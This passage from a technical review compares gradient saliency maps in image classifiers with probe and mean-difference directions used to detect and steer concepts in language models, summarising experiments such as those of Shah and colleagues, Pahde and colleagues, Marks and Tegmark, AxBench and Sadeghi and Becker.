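Lunk and colleagues also measured gradients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet. Networks trained against weak attacks were about as accurate as standard ones and had smaller, sparser gradients. The clean look of these maps depends partly on the kind of attack used in training. On one measure of sparsity, training against attacks on CIFAR-10 made gradients sparser only if the attacker's limit applied to each pixel separately, not to the overall length of the change.

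### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposed a geometric explanation. Photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and the paper treats this part as a smooth surface, or *manifold*. Moving along the surface turns a photograph into another plausible photograph, while moving off it adds something like static. A network is *off-manifold robust* if its output responds much less to changes off the surface than to changes in general.

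Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold share of the output's squared change equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. The gradients of an off-manifold robust network therefore look like plausible changes to a photograph. The theorem is close to a restatement, because the gradient determines how the output responds to tiny changes. It doesn't explain why robust training has this effect, and they acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of that.

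Their evidence comes mainly from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 using several kinds and strengths of robust training, each from ten random starts. For each photograph, they used an image-compressing network to estimate 128 directions along the manifold. They then measured how closely the gradients resembled the *score* from a diffusion model (an image generator), which is the direction of change that increases an image's probability fastest.

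| Amount of robust training | Response off the manifold | Response along the manifold | Accuracy | Resemblance to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Stronger than along it | High | High | Low |
| Moderate | Weaker than along it | About the same as before | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Weak | Falls | Falls steeply | Falls |

This is good evidence that moderate robust training makes gradients look natural, but weaker evidence that they show the signal. The diffusion model represents whole photographs, including their backgrounds. In the mug example without the clutter, photographs vary only in the shade of the mug and the lighting. The filter combines these two directions, so it lies entirely on the manifold. The classifier is perfectly off-manifold robust, but its gradient still marks the corner.

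Srinivas and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the gradients of robust networks lie on a *signal manifold*. They divide each image's pixels into a signal and a distractor, where the distractor is the largest part that is statistically independent of the class. In one theorem, they state that the best possible classifier has zero gradient at distractor pixels.

The mug example contradicts this theorem. The corner is independent of the class, so it is a distractor, but the best classifier has a large gradient there. The proof assumes that distractor pixels contribute the same term to the gradient for every class. That is true if the distractor and the signal are independent within each class, but here the lighting connects them. To see this, let c be the corner's average and m the mug's, and add a little noise of variance s to m. The logarithm of the photograph's probability, given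 y, then changes with c at the rate

−c/4 + (m − c − y)/s

which depends on y. Their argument about linear models has the same gap. It gives every input that is uncorrelated with the label a weight of zero, which is wrong for suppressors.

Their experiment with a known distractor could not reveal the problem. They placed a letter "A" above or below a handwritten digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network already responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. But the letter was always the same and did not overlap with the digit, so subtracting it could not have improved the classification. The experiment shows that robust training reduces the response to an irrelevant object, but not how it affects the response to an area that the network needs for cancellation.

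### Are the marked pixels the useful ones?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the maps by retraining. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient and made two new datasets, one that kept only the top k% of pixels and one that kept only the bottom k%, with the rest blanked. They then trained a new network on each and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking gives a difference of about zero.

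| Images and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, fully connected | Positive | Positive and much larger |
| Clothing, fully connected | About zero for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet in ten broad classes, ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

Three other architectures gave similar results. With 20% of the pixels kept, the differences were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training and about 15 after adversarial training.

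A negative difference means that the most strongly marked pixels were less useful than the most weakly marked ones. Cancellation can cause this, as in the mug example (again without the clutter). The 25 most strongly marked pixels are the corner, which gives an accuracy of 50%, and any 25 of the others give 69%, so the difference is −19 points. But a negative difference doesn't show that cancellation is the cause, and a positive one doesn't rule it out, because keeping both the mug and the corner gives perfect accuracy. The arrangement of the remaining pixels might also leak the class to the new network, because it depends on the original network's prediction.

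Shah and colleagues found a different cause in a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square patch that is the same in every image, stacked in random order. Their networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking the patch changed almost no predictions. Even so, the gradients of standard networks marked both the digit and the patch, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of standard networks also marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gradient marks places where informative features appear in other images, and called this *feature leakage*.

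The patch never varies, so the network has nothing to cancel. The cause is clearer in a simplified version of the dataset with ten inputs. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five inputs gives the class, and its gradient is 1 at all five, including the four that are zero. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal can occur. Switching to patterns wouldn't help, because each of the first five inputs has the same covariance with the class, 1/5.

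Adversarial training with a limit of 0.35 per input produced a network whose gradient marked only the input that contained the signal. An attacker can shift the sum of the five inputs by 1.75, enough to reverse its sign. The network could prevent this with a threshold that passes on only the part of each input beyond 0.35 in either direction, because an attacked signal is still at least 0.65 in size and an attacked zero is at most 0.35. The gradient is then zero at the empty inputs. Adversarial training can therefore clean up a gradient map without reducing any cancellation.

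Shah and colleagues also reported no leakage in robust networks with several other attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) measured the length of the Integrated Gradients scores in the uninformative patch and found considerable leakage.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy under attack (limit per pixel) |
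|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 0% |
| Adversarial, one-step attacks | 3.324 | 0% |
| Penalty on the gradient's length | 3.461 | 21% |
| Adversarial, many-step attacks | 2.313 | 28% |

Even the strongest adversarial training removed only about a third of the leakage, and the gradient penalty removed very little of it, although it made the network more robust. Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness is not enough to prevent leakage. Their measure does not compare the patch with the digit, so a network with smaller gradients everywhere would also get a lower value. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar leakage of 3.597 for a standard network.

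*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also found that more robust networks generally had more recognizable structure in their gradients. The geometric explanation has weaker support. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found that, even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the inputs assigned to a class vary matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance. However, that study did not measure gradients.

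A natural-looking map also doesn't mean that a network classifies images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,008 images designed to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree. In 10,080 judgments, people classified the images consistently, but individual networks mostly agreed with them no more often than chance.

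### Checks for a gradient map

To check the map against real data, an analyst can run the network on many real images and compute the covariance between each marked area and the difference between two class scores. In the mug example, the covariance is 1 for the mug's brightness and 0 for the corner's. A strongly marked area with a covariance near zero may cancel a disturbance. Comparing individual pixels makes sense only if the images are aligned, so ordinary photographs require a summary such as the average brightness of the background. The check also misses inputs that matter only in combination, as in the XOR problem.

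Another check is to plant a suppressor. For each training image, the analyst picks a random amount of brightness, regardless of class, and adds it to both the object and an empty corner. After training a new network on these images, the analyst swaps the corners between test images to see whether the network uses them. In the mug example, swapping raises the error rate from 0% to 36%. If the network uses the corner, the analyst can check whether the map marks it.

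This check needs a control, because Clark and colleagues found that maps mark a conspicuous watermark even if the network never saw one in training. The analyst trains a second network on images whose corners vary randomly in brightness, independently of the object's brightness. These corners look the same but are useless for cancelling. If the map marks the corner more strongly for the first network, cancellation is probably the reason. The comparison shows how the map treats suppressors in that kind of network, but not which areas are suppressors in the original one.

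To test whether a marked area carries information about the class, the analyst can train a classifier on that area alone and test it on new images. The area should be the same in every image so that its shape can't reveal the class. The analyst can also swap the area between images and check whether the original network performs worse.

| Classifier trained on the area alone | Original network after swapping | Likely explanation |
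|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | Worse | The area is informative, and the network uses it |
| Better than chance | Unchanged | The area is informative, but the network doesn't need it |
| Chance | Worse | The area is a suppressor, or is informative only in combination |
| Chance | Unchanged | The area is conspicuous, or the map has feature leakage |

In the third case, training a classifier on the rest of the image can help distinguish the two explanations. It still reaches 69% accuracy on the mug without the corner, because the corner only removes a disturbance. In a problem like XOR, it would do no better than chance on the remaining area alone.

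## Concept directions and probes inside networks

Researchers also train linear classifiers, called *probes*, on a network's *activations*, the numbers that one layer's neurons pass to the next. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a sentence is true or whether a picture contains stripes, the layer contains information about that concept. A probe can also score well by memorizing individual words. The usual control, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is to train a probe on randomly assigned labels as well.

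A probe has one weight per neuron, so its weights form a direction in the space of activations. Researchers often use this direction for more than detection. A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is supposed to point from the activations of examples without a concept towards those of examples with it, and it is usually the weight vector of a linear classifier. Some researchers also add a probe's weights to a language model's activations to *steer* the model towards a concept. Both uses treat the weights, which are a filter for detecting the concept, as if they were the pattern the concept produces in the activations.

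### Two classes with equal covariance

Let d be the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Let p be the share of examples that contain the concept.

If a fraction p of the examples have the concept (label 1) and the rest do not (label 0), the covariance of the activations with the label is p(1 − p)·d, where d is the difference between the two classes' mean activations. The label's variance is p(1 − p), so dividing the covariance by the variance gives d as the pattern.

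To find the filter, whiten the noise by multiplying the activations by Σ^(−1/2). There is then nothing to gain from cancelling, so the best direction runs straight from one class mean to the other, along Σ^(−1/2)·d. The score for an activation vector x is then

(Σ^(−1/2)·d)ᵀ·(Σ^(−1/2)·x) = (Σ⁻¹·d)ᵀ·x

so the filter in the original coordinates is Σ⁻¹·d. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this change of coordinates to prove that logistic regression finds the same direction, given unlimited Gaussian data.

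The Haufe transform turns this filter back into a multiple of d. The difference between the two directions suggests using the filter to read a concept and the pattern to write it. If the two sensors in the heartbeat example are neurons, the activations are y·(1, 0) + e·(1, 1) and the filter is (1, −1). Adding the filter to the activations has the same effect as raising y by 2 and lowering e by 1, so it changes the disturbance as well as the concept. Adding the pattern (1, 0) changes only y.

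The writing half of the rule does not always hold, however. If a later layer computes x1 − x2, a push of length 1 raises its output by 1.41 along the filter but by only 1 along the pattern. The pattern is the better direction for steering only if later layers read the concept differently from the probe, or if the change in e does harm elsewhere. Only experiments can show whether either condition holds.

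### Measuring how far a classifier's weights diverge

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of CAV in image classifiers, using concepts they inserted themselves. They stamped a date and time on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone age dataset. They also generated pictures of cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. They trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 on each dataset.

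For any of these images, they could compute the activations with and without the concept and take the difference as the true concept direction. They then measured its cosine similarity with the weights of a support vector machine (SVM) and with the difference of class means. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the difference of class means was significantly closer to the true direction, while the SVM weights separated the examples better. Rescaling the activations before training brought the SVM weights closer to the true direction, but the difference of class means was still closer.

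The mean difference had an advantage in this test. If a concept appears in a random selection of images, the difference of class means estimates the average shift the concept causes, which is nearly what Pahde and colleagues used as the true direction. It is more informative that classifiers that separated the classes well could point so far from that direction. Outside such controlled data, the mean difference also includes whatever accompanies the concept. If only melanomas have timestamps and the comparison images show all kinds of lesions, part of the difference will come from melanoma rather than the timestamp. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

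### Concept sensitivity scores

*Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV) measures whether a network's output depends on a concept. For each image that contains the concept, the analyst takes the dot product of the concept activation vector (CAV) and the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this product is positive, so a score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence.

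Suppose the output is x1 − x2 and the concept moves the activations along (1, 1). The output does not depend on the concept, and the pattern correctly gives a sensitivity of 1 − 1 = 0. If a distractor doubles the noise variance of the first neuron, the filter becomes proportional to (1, 2), and the computed sensitivity is 1 − 2 = −1. The gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score is 0, as if the concept always lowered the output. Pahde and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that the filter's sensitivity depended on the direction of the distractor, while the pattern's stayed at zero.

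The score adds to the problem because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and a better CAV doesn't change that. In this linear example, a mean difference with a small sampling error would give a sensitivity slightly above or below zero, so the score would again be 1 or 0.

The cartoon birds test the opposite case. Each class depends on one part, so a good network has to use that part, and the score should be far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible with CAVs based on mean differences, but closer to 0.5 with CAVs based on classifier weights. For ResNet18, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible with every kind of CAV.

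### Correcting a network that relies on an artefact

A network trained on the stamped images may learn that a timestamp indicates melanoma. One correction method trains it further with a penalty on the squared dot product of the gradient and the artefact's CAV. If the CAV is a filter, the penalty can be zero even when the output still depends on the artefact. In the two-neuron example, a network with the gradient (1, 1) incurs no penalty for the filter (1, −1), but its output still rises by 1 when the concept moves the activations by (1, 0).

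Pahde and colleagues corrected the networks with the weights of four types of classifier (lasso, logistic regression, ridge regression and support vector machine) and with the mean difference. They then inserted the artefact into every test image. The table gives the accuracies, with standard errors of about 0.01.

| Network and artefact | Uncorrected, artefact in all images | Best of four filters | Mean difference | Clean images, before and after correction with the mean difference |
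|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.82, 0.80 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76, 0.75 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84, 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87, 0.86 |

The mean difference performed best in five of the six cases, sometimes by a wide margin, but it lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean skin images by eight points. Pahde and colleagues suggest that ResNet18 did worse on the X-rays because other relevant signals correlate with the brightness direction. If they are right, the error comes from using the mean difference, which also picks up signals that correlate with the concept.

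On real artefacts the benefit was small. For VGG16 and sticking plasters in the skin images, accuracy with the artefact inserted was 0.79 after correction with the mean difference and 0.78 with the best filters. For EfficientNet-B0 the filters did better, with 0.82 against 0.79. This is a weak test of either direction, because the plasters had little effect on EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet18 even before correction, and the method for pasting them into test images was error-prone.

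### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction that represents truth in the LLaMA-2 language models. They recorded the activations near the end of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They used the mean difference d to change the model's behaviour, and Σ⁻¹·d to classify new statements from the dataset on which they had trained the probe.

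For statements from other datasets, they dropped the covariance correction and used d itself as the probe, because activations may vary differently in another dataset. This plain difference in means classified about as well as logistic regression in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but did worse in the 7-billion-parameter model. The advice to read activations with the filter therefore assumes that the disturbances stay the same across datasets.

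In the intervention experiment, the model labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. Marks and Tegmark added a direction learned from other statements to the activations of the false ones. An effect of 1 means that the model then labelled false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones, and 0 means that adding the direction changed nothing.

| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
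|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus negated versions | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus "x is smaller than y" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Text with a likely or unlikely last word | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

They also subtracted the directions from true statements to make the statements look false. Across both experiments, the mean difference had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons. All three exceptions involved the 70B model and true statements. In one of them, which used the city statements, logistic regression reached 0.99 and the mean difference 0.89.

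Part of the gap may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same probe score as the average true statement. The mean-difference push is then d itself, while the logistic regression push is only the component of d along the weights, which is shorter. In the two-neuron example, the pushes would be (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5).

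A successful intervention does not establish which concept a direction represents. The direction in the last row of the table came from text that was neither true nor false, and it classified truth worse than chance on some datasets. Intervening with it still worked on the Spanish statements, perhaps because the true statements also tended to be more probable (a correlation of 0.95).

Deleting the pattern d from the activations stops any linear classifier from detecting the concept. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which implies that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess once the two class means are equal. Deleting a single direction makes the means equal only if that direction is d. In the two-neuron example, deleting the pattern leaves only e at the second neuron. Deleting the filter leaves y/2 + e at both neurons, so a new probe can still partly recover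 y.

### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering on a larger scale, using two sizes of the language model Gemma-2 and 500 concepts for each of four layers. Each method had 144 training examples per concept. For steering, another language model rated the outputs from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The three ratings were combined so that a low rating on any of them heavily reduced the final score. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each method and concept, so steering too weakly can't explain the differences between methods.

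| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Steering with the mean difference worked more than twice as well as steering with the probe, but both worked poorly compared with asking the model to include the concept. The probe, which is a filter, was no better than the mean difference at detecting concepts. The detection task may have been too easy to require noise cancellation, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

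ReFT-r1 departs further from the rule by using the same vector to read and to write. It matched the best methods at detection and was far better than the mean difference at steering. Its training rewards the vector for making the model produce the desired text as well as for matching the activations. The difference of class means is therefore not always the best direction for steering. Training a vector for steering does not guarantee success either, since another method in the benchmark that did only this scored 0.026.

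A *sparse autoencoder* learns to break activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. It has separate directions for the two roles because it uses one set of weights to detect each feature and another to rebuild the activations from the features. Wu and colleagues detected with the first set and steered with the second. When they chose the features that detected each concept best in the training data, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report much better steering after selecting and labelling the features differently, so the low steering score partly reflects the choice of features.

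### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the filter and the pattern:

(Σ + λ·I)⁻¹·d

As with the ridge-penalized brain decoders, increasing λ moves the direction from the filter towards d. Sadeghi and Becker also needed the penalty because they had fewer examples than neurons, so Σ had no inverse. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance of a neuron within a class.

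The experiments used three language models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) and two concepts, the truth of answers to tricky questions and the sentiment of reviews. To compare directions fairly, each push along a direction was adjusted until it changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

Detection worked best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Unlike in AxBench, correcting for covariance clearly improved detection. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. A check at ten depths in each model gave the same order in 59 of 60 cases.

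How badly a probe steers varies more. The table gives the probe's steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's. Sadeghi and Becker used different texts for the probe and the steering test in the main experiment, then matched them in a second version.

| Concept and model | Main experiment | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truth, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truth, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
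| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In the main experiment, the best sentiment probes (at τ or 3τ) steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. With matched texts, that gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best probe was also closer to the mean difference, at 3τ to 32τ, so the last column makes sentiment probes look somewhat worse than they were. The 1.30 for Gemma instead arose because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect to about a third.

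A third concept was whether the model can answer a question. Steering with the probe made Qwen and Gemma decline to answer about as often as steering with the mean difference did. The probe was weaker only in LLaMA.

Sadeghi and Becker could predict much of the steering curve by assuming that only the component of a push that lies along d affects behaviour. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. In terms of the two-neuron example, this suggests that later layers do not subtract disturbances the way the best probe does, because a layer that did would respond most strongly to a push along the probe. But the predictions were too low for the effect of intermediate directions on sentiment, and too low throughout for Gemma, so other directions matter in those cases too.

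Rescaling activations also affects filters and patterns differently. If one neuron's activations become ten times as large, its entry in the pattern grows tenfold and its entry in the filter shrinks to a tenth. Filters and patterns need different rules when a linear map transfers them between models. A pattern is a displacement, so the map applies to it directly, but a filter requires the transpose of the map from the target model back to the source. Using these rules, Sadeghi and Becker found that transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance detection, and transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. The two ranges measure different things, and part of the loss may come from the maps.

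### Information that the network does not use

A probe may read information that does not influence the network's output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) tested this on a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, and compared the features most aligned with the probe's weights with those that affected the model's answers. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features in both sets reversed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones.

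The mean difference does not solve this problem, because it includes every feature that varies with the concept, whether or not later layers use it. Tiwari and colleagues found considerably more of the influential features when they combined the probe's weights with statistics on the features' activations, but they still needed interventions to tell which features the model used.
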